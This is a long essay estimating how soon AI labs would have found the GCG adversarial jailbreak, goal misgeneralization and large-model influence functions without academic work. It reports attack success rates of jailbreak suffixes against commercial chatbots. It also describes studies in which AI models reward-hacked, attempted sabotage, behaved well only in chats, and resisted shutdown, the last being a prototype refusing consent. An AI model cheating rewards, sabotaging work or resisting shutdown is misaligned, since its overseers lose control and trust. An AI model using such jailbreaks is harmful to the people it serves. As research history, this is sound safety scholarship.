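On Vicuna, AutoPrompt was almost as good as GCG at getting the model to comply. This small gap means that the earlier tool, AutoPrompt, was already good enough, and that people lacked a reason to use it to search for jailbreaks. Anyone who ran it on Vicuna with the right goal could have had a dramatic result in April 2023. A lab could have had one even earlier by running it on a model of its own, if that model was as easy to break.

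On Llama-2, the best single text from AutoPrompt worked on 36% of the requests, and the best from GCG worked on 88%. With a gap that large, someone using AutoPrompt, the earlier tool, would also have had to improve it to match GCG. The full result was therefore further off than the Vicuna numbers suggest. But a safety team that found a string of nonsense defeating its model on a third of harmful requests would still have been alarmed, and would probably have put more people on the problem.

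The comparison makes AutoPrompt look better than it would have on its own, because Zou and colleagues gave it the other ingredients of their attack, including the goal and the method of making one text work for many requests. A lab that downloaded AutoPrompt in 2022 would have had to come up with those as well. Zou and colleagues say that all their ingredients had appeared in very similar forms before, but people often fail to combine known ideas.

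The choice of tool also mattered. The same experiments included GBDA and PEZ, another program from 2023, and neither succeeded more than 11% of the time on any task. A lab that started with either could have spent months on it and concluded that chatbots resist this kind of attack. The Google DeepMind team had started with GBDA and ARCA, but its puzzles kept it from drawing that conclusion.

Other academics were also working on automated jailbreak search. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Maryland and New York University, reports that PEZ had already got past the safeguards of Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Yuxin Wen, who led the work on PEZ, co-wrote the paper. So without the GCG group, another university might well have found automated jailbreak search before the labs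 did.

### The labs' earlier opportunity

Searches like GCG require access to the internals of a safety-trained chatbot, which few people outside the labs had before Vicuna's release. The labs had such models earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and by September Anthropic had published results on models with up to 52 billion parameters that it had trained to be harmless. AutoPrompt's code had been public for nearly two years by then. The university group published GCG about four months after Vicuna's release, while the labs had comparable materials for at least ten months and published no similar search.

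The formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much weight to give the ten months in which no lab published such a search. If the labs together would have published at a steady rate of 2 per year, an average wait of six months, the probability of no publication in ten months would be exp(−2 × 10/12), or about 19%. With an average wait of a year, it would be about 43%. The lack of a publication therefore makes it less likely that a lab would have published very quickly, but doesn't rule it out.

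But the labs' interest probably grew during those ten months. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the public was soon writing jailbreaks for it by hand. Zou and colleagues suggest that getting harmful answers out of a language model became a reasonable goal only once models were powerful enough for the answers to matter. If so, the apparent lack of activity in 2022 is weak evidence of how fast a lab would have moved in the second half of 2023, and the June paper is better evidence.

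The labs' much greater computing power seems not to have mattered much. Jain and colleagues estimated that an attack like GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier. A university group could still run it, using computing time from the Center for AI Safety and grants from US military and science agencies.

### Attacks that carried over to commercial chatbots

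GCG became news because text developed on small open models also worked on commercial chatbots. Zou and colleagues tried 388 harmful requests on five commercial models, first without text from GCG and then with it.

| Commercial model | Complied with the plain request | Complied with at least one GCG text added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 47.9% |
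| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.0% | 66.0% |

These figures are the best case for the attacker, because a request counts as broken if any of several texts worked, and PaLM-2 had eight chances to fail on each. On GPT-3.5, the best short text alone worked on 47.4% of requests, and a longer text that combined three of them worked on 79.6%. Elsewhere the paper gives somewhat different numbers for the OpenAI models, including 53.6% for GPT-4, but every version shows the same large increase.

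It would be easy to assume that a lab would have found this too, but labs had less reason to look for it.

A researcher at OpenAI can search for weaknesses in GPT-4 directly, so only people without that access need to develop an attack on another model and hope it works on GPT-4 too. The university group's lack of access pushed it towards the finding that mattered most to the public, which was that keeping a model's internals secret did not protect it.

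Researchers had long known that doctored pictures which fool one image classifier often fool another. Zou and colleagues also report that about half of a set of short prompts developed with ARCA on GPT-2 worked on a larger OpenAI model. Carlini and Nasr would surely have thought of trying to transfer jailbreaks between chatbots. But a lab would be reluctant to publish a paper on breaking named chatbots, so it would probably have found the weakness some time before it told anyone how far the attack spread.

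### How the labs reacted

Three of the four companies that saw preliminary results before publication gave Metz a statement. Anthropic's interim head of policy, Michael Sellitto, told him the company was researching ways to block such attacks and that "there is more work to be done". OpenAI's spokeswoman thanked the researchers for the disclosure and said the company was consistently working to make its models more robust. Google's spokesman said Bard already had important guardrails, which the company would keep improving.

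None of the three companies claimed to have already known about the attack. This is only weak evidence that they hadn't, because a company gains nothing by announcing that it left a known vulnerability open. Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who also worked at Google on AI security, called the paper "a game changer" that could force the whole industry to rethink its guardrails. His reaction suggests that a specialist with ties to one of the labs considered the attack new.

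The companies' products are better evidence. The attacks worked on chatbots that millions of people were using, even though a partial defence took little effort. Jain and colleagues showed within weeks that a simple filter, which flags text too improbable to be normal language, caught practically every GCG text they tried. The filter also flagged between 6% and 9% of ordinary requests on average, so a company could not have blocked everything it caught. But a lab that had known about the attack for months could have used such a filter to pick out requests for a closer look. Anthropic may have had a similar filter, since Zou and colleagues suspected that Claude's chat interface was screening incoming text. The simplest explanation for the attacks' success on OpenAI's and Google's chatbots is that those companies had not prepared for this kind of attack.

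After the paper came out, each company blocked the specific texts in it but still could not block such attacks in general, according to a WIRED report reposted on a blog as *Defy All Defenses* (2023). Kolter sent the magazine new attack texts that worked on both ChatGPT and Bard, and said his group had thousands.

### How long the labs would have taken

If the four university authors had worked on something else in 2023, but the academic programs and the Google DeepMind team had stayed the same, a frontier lab would probably have published an equivalent attack after a delay of three months to a year. The delay could have been as short as three months if Carlini, Nasr or a colleague had soon tried AutoPrompt with a better goal. The university group needed at most four months after Vicuna's release, and the Google DeepMind team already had much of the groundwork. The delay could have reached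 a year if the lab had spent a few months on the wrong tools and a few more getting a paper about breaking commercial chatbots through company review.

The delay could also have been much longer, because the case for a fast lab depends heavily on one team. If its members had moved on to other things, the labs' red teams might not have pursued this kind of attack, since they had already considered it and passed it over. As a rough judgement, suppose there was an 80% chance that the labs' average wait was six months and a 20% chance that it was three years. Over a five-year horizon, the expected acceleration would be nearly 11 months, although there would be an even chance of a lab publishing within about five months. The delay until anyone published would have been shorter, perhaps two to six months, because the groups behind ARCA and PEZ were also close.

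Taking away the academic precursors makes a bigger difference. Without HotFlip, AutoPrompt and ARCA, a lab would have had to work out how to search through text efficiently. Academics took more than five and a half years to get from HotFlip to GCG, but that overstates the difficulty, since for most of that time there were no chatbots worth attacking and hardly anyone was trying. A lab with experts on image attacks and an urgent reason to try could have gone much faster. One to three years after July 2023 seems a fair estimate for when a lab would have found an attack like GCG, though there is much less evidence for this range than for the one without GCG's authors.

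Even without academic work, labs would probably have had automated tools for finding readable jailbreaks by 2024. DeepMind's method of having one model write questions for another owed little to HotFlip or the methods that grew out of it, and someone could have used it against safety-trained chatbots at any time. *GPT-Red* cites GPTFUZZER, a 2023 program that generated readable jailbreaks automatically. Such tools would have exposed many of the same weaknesses, but would have been less likely to reveal that a near-gibberish string, worked out on a small open model, could jailbreak several companies' chatbots at once.

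## Would labs have found goal misgeneralization by themselves?

A team at Google DeepMind was already looking for an automated jailbreak search when outsiders published one. There is no similar sign that a lab was working on a demonstration of goal misgeneralization in May 2021, when a team from the AI Safety Camp produced the first. Yet OpenAI had already built the game the team used, trained an agent to play it, and closely studied the agent's internals, so the volunteers mostly had to change the position of the game's coin. An early proposal for the experiment had also come out of research at OpenAI.

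### Moving the coin

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) created the game, CoinRun, at OpenAI for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. It resembles a simpler Sonic the Hedgehog. An agent, meaning a program that learns by trial and error, starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin. The objective is correct because the designers wanted the agent to collect the coin and gave it a fixed reward only for that. Software generates an endless supply of different levels, but always puts the coin at the far right.

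During training, an agent that heads for the coin earns exactly the same reward as one that heads for the right-hand end. To find out which kind they had, the AI Safety Camp team trained an agent on ordinary levels and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) report in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* that the agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, collecting the coin only by accident.

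Agents that fail in a new setting usually die or get stuck because they can't handle it. This agent handled the new setting well but used its skills to pursue the wrong goal, so the team treated this as a different kind of failure.

The failure was also easy to reduce. When the team trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in only 2% of levels, the failure became about a third as common, as a commenter called adamShimi noted. A developer who knows that the coin's position matters can therefore fix much of the problem by changing a small share of the training levels. But a lab whose training levels happened to vary a little more would have seen much less of the failure, and might never have noticed it. adamShimi also pointed out that, oddly, agents died or got stuck more often when more of their training levels had randomly placed coins.

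The team found related behaviour in three other experiments.

| Game | In training | In testing | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a gem | A yellow gem in a random place | A yellow star and a red gem | Almost always went to the yellow star |
| Keys and chests, with a reward for each chest opened | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

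The gem is weak evidence of a wrong goal, because nothing in training settled whether colour or shape mattered. The keys are more interesting, because the agent needed them to open chests but kept collecting them when it already had more than it could use. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys at the top of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

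Even "reach the end of the level" only loosely describes what the CoinRun agent learned. One part of the agent chooses actions, and another estimates future reward. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept moving right all 114 times it got there, even though its estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall. So the first part had learned to move right, while the second had learned to assign high value to being at the wall. The coin made no discernible difference to the estimate.

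### What OpenAI already had

OpenAI released CoinRun in December 2018 to measure overfitting, in which an agent learns its training levels but can't play new ones. Researchers at the time usually tested agents on the levels they had trained on. OpenAI called this "testing on your training set" in its web announcement, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*. In the paper of the same title, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, trained one more on an unlimited supply, and tested them all on new levels. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did substantially worse on the new ones. The agent with the unlimited supply, which saw about 2 million levels, did best.

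The new levels came from the same generator as the old ones, so the coin was at the far right in those too. An agent that ignored the coin and ran right would have got a perfect score. OpenAI's main method for reducing overfitting was to train on more levels, which could not have exposed the problem because every extra level had the coin in the same place.

OpenAI could easily have moved the coin. Along with CoinRun, it described a harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters several coins at random. But Cobbe and colleagues trained new agents for that game, which had to search for coins from the start. They reported no test of an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels and then given a level with the coin in an unexpected place.

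Two years later OpenAI came closer. For *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues used a tool that highlights which parts of the picture raise or lower an agent's estimate of its chance of success. Coins raised the estimate, and at one point it jumped from 95% to 98% because the agent mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. A coin on the screen always meant that the end of the level was near, so these readings fit an agent trying to reach the end just as well as one trying to reach the coin, though a reader could easily have concluded that it was after the coin.

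Hilton and colleagues even described this ambiguity. They noticed that their tool sometimes gave readings with the wrong sign, and guessed that this happened because some objects tend to appear together, such as the coin and the long wall at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. The agent could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with much the same result. They didn't mention a third possibility, adding nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall, which is roughly what the volunteers later found.

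They also had the means to test it. When they edited the agent so that it no longer responded to saws, the share of levels it lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they instead changed the game to make the saws invisible, the original agent lost 32.20% of levels to them. If they had hidden or moved the coin in the same way, they would probably have seen the agent run to the end regardless, but they published no such test. They were mainly interested in what makes a network interpretable, and blinding an agent to a hazard is a good way to check an interpretation, because the agent should die more often if the interpretation is right.

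OpenAI had the tools to find goal misgeneralization but didn't ask whether a trained agent would pursue the wrong goal in new situations, although Hilton and colleagues had written down most of the reason for asking. The Google DeepMind team that narrowly missed GCG had the opposite problem, because it asked the right question but used the wrong tools.

When the volunteers posted their results, Hilton replied that the agent was "best described as trying to get to the end of the level". He didn't dispute the main result, but he raised a technical problem with one part of their work. They had used OpenAI's own tool to show that moving the coin mostly stopped it from raising the agent's estimate, but they had applied the tool to a slightly different version of the game from the one OpenAI's agent had learned on, which could account for some of the change. He didn't mention that anyone at OpenAI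 had tried the experiment before. If he had tried it himself, he would probably have said so in such a friendly and detailed comment, though company rules might have stopped him.

### A public to-do list

The idea behind the experiment was two years old by then. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) imagined an agent trained to reach doors in a maze where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent might go to the doors, or it might go skilfully to the red objects. In their words, "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". They were mostly worried about systems that run their own search for ways to achieve a goal, and about an extreme case in which such a system behaves well during training only because it has learned to appear aligned. The paper has no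 experiments.

Labs had some part in this too. In 2018, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published the idea of a "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward used to train a system and the goal the system appears to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues took account of this idea and thanked Leike, Christiano and Shah for feedback. Christiano had publicly discussed related worries in 2016, before he guided research at OpenAI.

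In September 2019 Evan Hubinger posted *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, a list of proposals that anyone could take up. One was to train an agent in a setting where several simple goals would explain the reward equally well, then test it where those goals would lead to different behavior, and look for cases where it competently pursues the wrong one. Hubinger thought a clear demonstration could help persuade people that the problem was real. He described the list as part of research he had done at OpenAI, with guidance from Christiano. So by late 2019 OpenAI had released the game, and research done there had produced a description of the experiment, but nobody at the company seems to have used the game to run it.

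Later that month Hubinger said this was the experiment he most wanted someone to do. Within days Matthew Barnett posted the design for keys and chests, comparing the agent to people who crave calories because their ancestors were short of them. Rohin Shah, then at the University of California, Berkeley, had written a similar proposal. He said he didn't plan to work on it soon and invited others to do it.

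All of this was public for 20 months before anyone published the result. If the labs together had been likely to do the experiment at a steady rate, with an average wait of six months, the chance of seeing no result from them in those 20 months would be exp(−20/6), or about 4%. With an average wait of one year it would be 19%, and with two years 43%. This is strong evidence against the idea that labs were only months away from the result in September 2019, unless one of them did the experiment without publishing it.

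Researchers may have delayed the experiment partly because they thought it was harder than it was. Hubinger suspected that it would need a physics simulator and perhaps a specially designed network. Shah doubted that existing networks would learn general enough skills in simple games, and wanted something as realistic as Minecraft so that other researchers would find the result convincing. The volunteers used standard training methods and games adapted from ones that OpenAI had released for free. Lee Sharkey, a member of the team, suggested the games and thought of moving the coin. People at a lab had good reasons to put the experiment off if they expected a large engineering project with an uncertain result, and already believed what it was meant to show.

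Shah had joined DeepMind by the time the volunteers finished. He and Hubinger advised them throughout, so a lab employee helped with the demonstration before it was published. In the Alignment Newsletter, which Shah wrote in a personal capacity, he was glad that the experiments had "finally been run". He had known what to do for almost two years and had worked at a lab for part of that time, but had left it to somebody else. He probably wouldn't have written "finally" if DeepMind had been about to publish its own version.

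### Why lists of flawed rewards didn't lead there

A sceptic could answer that labs were already studying agents that do the wrong thing. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and outscored human players without finishing the race. DeepMind later published an article on specification gaming, which it defined as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Its researchers had collected dozens of examples.

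But someone looking for specification gaming would look at behaviour during training. The boat scored highly on the course it had trained on, and anyone who watched a recording could see that something was wrong. The CoinRun agent showed no visible problem during training, because it got high scores by doing what its designers wanted. To find the failure, someone had to suspect that the agent might have learned a different goal, guess which one, and build a test in which the two goals led to different behaviour.

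Also, the boat's high score hides its failure, whereas the CoinRun agent's low score doesn't show what is unusual about how it failed. An agent that runs expertly past the coin looks the same on a chart of test results as one that falls into a pit. Researchers studying overfitting expected low scores on unfamiliar levels and already had an explanation for them.

So finding more flawed rewards wouldn't have produced an example of a system learning the wrong goal from a correct reward. It might even have delayed finding such an example, since people who keep finding flaws in rewards will naturally conclude that the solution is better rewards.

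The labs' earlier work did help the volunteers present their result. jbkjr and Langosco hoped that their examples would illustrate this problem as well as the boat had illustrated flawed rewards. Another commenter, Neel Nanda, urged them to post short clips, because people had found the boat video funny and easy to share.

### What DeepMind found in its own agent

The best evidence that a lab would have found goal misgeneralization by itself comes from DeepMind. In October 2022, less than a year and a half after the volunteers, its researchers published *Goal Misgeneralization*, which gave several new examples. They had found one "in the wild", in an agent that DeepMind had built for another purpose.

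The agent came from a project on cultural transmission, which means learning by watching others. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) explain in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that the agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. In training, an expert showed the way, so the agent earned reward by following it. After training, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following the anti-expert even though it could observe that its reward was negative.

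Nobody had designed the agent to fail like this. In *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*, Kaufmann asked how much coaxing the examples had needed, and Shah answered that the ones found in the wild had needed none. The invented examples were harder to produce. For a game in which an agent should stop collecting shields once it no longer needs protection from monsters, the team had to adjust the setup "quite a bit" before the results were clean.

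DeepMind would probably have found the behaviour itself in 2022 even if the volunteers had never met. Its cultural-transmission team had its own agent, needed nothing from CoinRun to train it, and proposed its own remedy, so the team had evidently thought about what happens when the agent has a bad guide.

It is less clear that anyone would have called this a wrong goal. The project aimed to make an agent that learns from others, and trusting a bad teacher sounds like an ordinary limitation of that approach. A team writing up the project could have covered it in a paragraph on unreliable demonstrators. Edward Hughes, who worked on the agent, pointed the example out to colleagues who were writing about goal misgeneralization. He could do that because the category existed and people at his company were collecting instances of it.

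Those colleagues had not learned of the category only from the volunteers. Shah had known the theory since 2019 and had written his own proposal for an experiment. If the AI Safety Camp team had worked on something else, he could still have recognized the sphere-following agent as an example when he heard about it. He would have been much less likely to recognize it if Hubinger and colleagues had also never written their paper and nobody had argued about the theory on public forums.

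DeepMind also extended the idea beyond the volunteers' results, which came only from agents in games, tested after their training had ended. Shah and colleagues showed that language models can go wrong in the same way without further training. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then calculated an answer. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?". Another example involved an agent that keeps learning while it acts. It had learned to chop down trees as fast as possible and nearly wiped them out, although it would have earned more by leaving some to regrow.

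Ideas went from DeepMind to the academics as well. The first version of the academic paper used an informal notion of what it means for an agent to have a goal. For a later version, Langosco and colleagues borrowed a method from earlier work that Laurent Orseau, the DeepMind researcher who then joined them, had done with others. The method compares two explanations of a system's behavior. In one, the system is an "agent" pursuing some goal, and in the other it is a "device" that reacts to its observations by a fixed rule. The first explanation gives a sequence of actions τ the probability p_agt(τ), and the second gives it p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization then means that the system earns little reward in the new setting while p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ).

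Orseau's experiment tested this definition on a small grid. When a system went straight to where its target used to be, the method gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. When a system got stuck because its own starting point had moved, the probability was about 7%. Langosco and colleagues admit that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger settings, so it is more useful for making the concept precise than for detecting the failure in a commercial model.

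### Would labs have met it in their own models by now?

Labs now train much more capable systems, on far more varied tasks, than anyone did in 2021, and they have seen those systems learn things that nobody intended. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on coding exercises from Anthropic's production training in which cheating could succeed. The model learned to cheat. It also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users, although nobody had rewarded it for doing either.

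This result is more alarming than an agent running past a coin, and Anthropic had the commercial reasons to look for it that Schoen described. But the study doesn't show that Anthropic would have found goal misgeneralization this way, because the training began with a reward that the model could cheat, and a reader could attribute everything that followed to that reward.

Another of its findings is closer to goal misgeneralization. After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in longer tasks that it carried out by itself. The reward for good behaviour in chats may have been sound, but the model had learned something narrower than its trainers wanted. A company that sells such models would surely have noticed this by 2025, even without the published research on coins.

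A lab that saw goal misgeneralization might not have recognized it, because such cases are hard to classify. For example, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it would still advise a user on how to rob a grocery store. That looks like a model pursuing helpfulness at the expense of everything else. However, OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first during training. The DeepMind team asked InstructGPT's developers, who guessed that some raters would have given such an answer a high score and others a low one. This is goal misgeneralization if the raters would have preferred a polite refusal, because the model then learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. If they would have preferred the robbery advice, the reward itself was wrong.

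When a commercial model pursues the wrong goal, it is often impossible to tell whether the reward was wrong or the model learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, because nobody can say exactly what thousands of human judgements rewarded. In CoinRun, the only reward is for reaching the coin. The volunteers' small game was therefore better than the labs' own products would have been for showing that a correct reward is not enough, and the labs' much larger computers gave them no advantage.

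Anthropic's study isn't independent of the earlier work, since Hubinger co-wrote it. He had joined the company by the time of AXRP's podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), in which he described deliberately producing examples of such failures so that Anthropic could test its safeguards on them. Shah had also moved, from Berkeley to DeepMind. Two of the labs acquired the idea partly by hiring people who already had it, so it is hard to use their later work as evidence of what they would have done without it.

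### Finding, naming and recognizing

Without the AI Safety Camp team, but with the 2019 theory and proposals in place, a lab would probably have published a clear demonstration six months to two years later. DeepMind is the most likely to have done so, because Shah worked there and by 2022 it had its own example that didn't depend on CoinRun. The delay could have been as short as six months because the experiment was so easy, or as long as two years if DeepMind's researchers had needed more time without the volunteers' results to build on. Assuming an average delay of 18 months, the formula used earlier gives an expected acceleration of about 17 months over five years.

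That is longer than the 11 months for GCG, but each month probably mattered less. GCG exposed a weakness in chatbots that millions of people were using. In 2021, goal misgeneralization affected agents in small games, and the companies had no product to fix. Having the result earlier helped mainly by giving researchers time to study the failure before they trained systems in which it could do damage.

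The term "goal misgeneralization" came from Shah, so the labs needed no outside help to name the problem. Hughes's example suggests that a name matters because people can report a kind of failure only if they know someone is collecting examples of it.

Outsiders deserve the most credit for recognizing that goal misgeneralization is a separate problem, which a perfect reward would not solve. When labs would have recognized this by themselves is also the hardest part to estimate. DeepMind had the idea of a reward-result gap in 2018, and in 2020 D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, showed that models that perform equally well in testing can behave very differently in use. Someone at a lab could have combined those two ideas. But OpenAI's researchers worked with CoinRun for two years and described the ambiguity between the coin and the wall without seeing it as a safety problem. If nobody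 outside had argued for the idea, it seems reasonable to guess that labs would have taken two to four more years to recognize the problem. That would have been between 2021 and 2023 at the earliest, and perhaps only when their own coding agents began to misbehave.

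## Would labs have traced large models' behaviour to training data without academic methods?

In the third case, a lab published first. Anthropic's August 2023 study traced answers from language models with up to 52 billion parameters back to individual training texts. The question is how far the company would have got without the methods academics had built over several decades and the academics who came to Anthropic to use them.

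### How an influence function works

An influence function estimates the effect of giving one training example a little more weight. A plain average can show how. Suppose ten numbers have an average of 5, and someone adds an eleventh number, 15. The average is a model with one parameter, θ, and training it means choosing the θ with the lowest average loss, where the loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)².

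The calculation starts with the gradient of the new example's loss, which is how fast that loss changes as θ increases. At θ = 5 the gradient is 5 − 15 = −10, which is negative, so raising θ would improve the fit to the new number.

The Hessian measures how sharply the loss on the existing data curves around the current θ. If it curves sharply, even a small change in θ makes the model fit the old data much worse, so a new example can't shift θ far. The formula therefore multiplies by the inverse of the Hessian. For the average, the Hessian is 1, so θ rises at a rate of 10 for each unit of weight on the new number. The new number gets the same one-tenth weight as each original number, so the predicted shift is 10 × 1/10, or 1.0.

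The true new average is 65/11, or about 5.91, a shift of 0.91. The formula overshoots because it assumes that the new number's pull stays constant, when it weakens as the average moves towards 15. The error shrinks quickly with more data. With a thousand numbers at the start, the formula would have predicted a shift of 0.01, and the true shift would have been 0.00999.

The last ingredient is the gradient of whatever behaviour someone wants to explain. If a shop sets a price at three times the average, the price moves three times as fast as θ, and the formula predicts that the new number will raise it by 3. Put together, the formula is:

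influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on the training example z, H is the Hessian, and ∇f(θ) is the gradient of the behaviour f. In a language model, θ is a list of billions of numbers, and f is usually the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular answer. An influence of 1 would mean that one more copy of a training text makes the whole answer about 2.7 times as likely.

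### Why a large network makes this hard

The average has one parameter, so its Hessian is a single number. A network's Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, because moving one parameter changes how much it helps to move another. A laptop can invert the Hessian of a network with 3,000 parameters, which has 9 million entries. The Hessian of a network with 52 billion parameters would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many for any computer to store.

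Koh and Liang, who brought influence functions into deep learning, avoided this problem with an iterative method that never forms the whole matrix. It refines an estimate, often thousands of times, and each round takes at least as much computation as a gradient. It also has to start again for each answer being explained. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* that iterative methods in their experiments gave no usable estimates within a practical time.

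Leaving out the Hessian saves computation, but it can ruin the result. When Grosse and colleagues tried this on a model with 810 million parameters, the training texts with the highest scores had no noticeable relationship to the answer.

They instead used an approximation called EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature). The older version, K-FAC, ignores interactions between layers of the network, which leaves a separate block of the Hessian for each layer. It then replaces each block with a combination of two much smaller matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other describing how the gradients at its outputs vary together.

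For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its block has a trillion entries. K-FAC's two matrices have a million entries each, and inverting them separately gives the inverse of the whole approximate block. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, which makes the approximation more accurate. Once a lab has done this for a model, it can reuse the result for any number of answers.

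### Where the pieces came from

Hampel's 1974 work belonged to a branch of statistics that studies whether a few data points have an outsized effect on a result. In 2017 Koh and Liang, then at Stanford, used the formula to find mislabelled training examples, among other things.

Martens and Grosse, at the University of Toronto, published K-FAC in 2015 as a way to train networks faster. In 2018, George and colleagues, in Montreal, added the correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC. At that point, nobody had used EK-FAC to compute influence functions.

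By 2021 influence functions had a poor reputation because several groups had found their predictions inaccurate for modern networks. Bae and colleagues, mostly in Toronto, worked out why in 2022. The classical formula assumes that training reaches a single best solution, but a large network has many equally good ones, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them.

Researchers concluded that influence functions answer a slightly different question than intended. They estimate how the model would change if it fitted one example a little better while staying close to its current parameters and outputs. That question has a clear answer even for a half-trained network. The field was well established by the time of the Anthropic study. A long academic survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), had appeared eight months earlier.

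Roger Grosse, the first author of the Anthropic study, had co-written both the K-FAC paper and the 2022 paper, so it is hard to separate the academic methods from the people who brought them to the lab. If K-FAC had existed but Grosse had stayed in Toronto, someone at Anthropic would still have had to notice that a method for speeding up training could make a discredited way of explaining models workable.

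### What Anthropic's study added

In a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse described himself as a visiting researcher at Anthropic, working with two of his students, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil. The three were the study's core contributors. He said the work relied heavily on Bae's PhD research and Nelson Elhage had built the core infrastructure. The paper also lists Elhage, who had no Toronto affiliation, as the core infrastructure contributor.

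EK-FAC was so fast that the team at first thought of it as a naive baseline, but it was about as accurate as the slow iterative method.

The second obstacle was that searching the training data required a gradient for every text considered. Computing gradients for all of a model's training data would have taken as much computation as training the model, and the team would have had to repeat it for each answer. It first tried checking only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the question and answer. But this missed the most interesting cases, in which a text influences an answer without sharing its wording. So the team compressed its calculations for each answer until those for about 50 answers fitted in memory together, then ran them all against the same 10 million or so texts.

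Earlier studies had used influence functions only on models with up to 300 million parameters, and this study used a model more than 170 times as large. The size mattered because small models gave uninformative results. One test used an exchange in which a user told an early prototype of Claude that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The prototype refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning.

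For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential texts, including one about Anglican bishops in the American colonies, merely shared words such as "existing" with this answer. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, seems lonely and wants the crew to stay. Another influential text was about a man dying of thirst in a desert. This suggests the prototype was imitating characters who want to live, which is less worrying than if it were planning to protect itself.

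In the larger models, English training texts also influenced responses in other languages. The team translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish, then measured how much the ten English texts that had most influenced the original also influenced the translations. In the smallest model, they had almost no influence. In the largest, Grosse said, they influenced the translations as much as they had the English version.

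The models also did not seem to be reciting their training texts. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. But even the most influential texts generally had too little effect to explain an answer by themselves, so each answer drew on many texts.

Grosse and colleagues state their study's limits clearly. They checked their estimates against a quantity that Bae and colleagues had defined in 2022, but didn't retrain any large model to see what changed. The models they studied were smaller than the prototype whose answers the team wanted to explain, and hadn't been through fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The team also searched only a fraction of the training data. They could therefore identify which texts made an answer available to the model, but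 not why the finished assistant gave it.

Anthropic had its own reasons to trace models' behaviour to training data. In March 2023, its *Core Views on AI Safety* asked whether a model that plays a deceptive AI is harmlessly repeating its training data or has absorbed the behaviour as part of its concept of an AI assistant. It mentioned work on tracing outputs back to training data and named influence functions. However, it was published only five months before the study, when the project was evidently under way, so it can't show that the company would have chosen the same method without its visitors.

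### Google's other route

Google had been working on data attribution since at least 2020, for a more commercial reason. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, wanted to improve training data, for instance by finding examples with the wrong label. Their method, TracIn, avoids the Hessian by following the training process itself. Each time a network learns from an example, its loss on some test case goes up or down slightly, and TracIn adds up these changes. Replaying every step would be impractical, so the usable version relies on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

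TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z′, θᵢ)

Here z is the training example, z′ is the test case, θᵢ is the model at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ is the training step size around that checkpoint. The score is high when learning from z moves the parameters in a direction that also helps with z′. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that using only some checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate.

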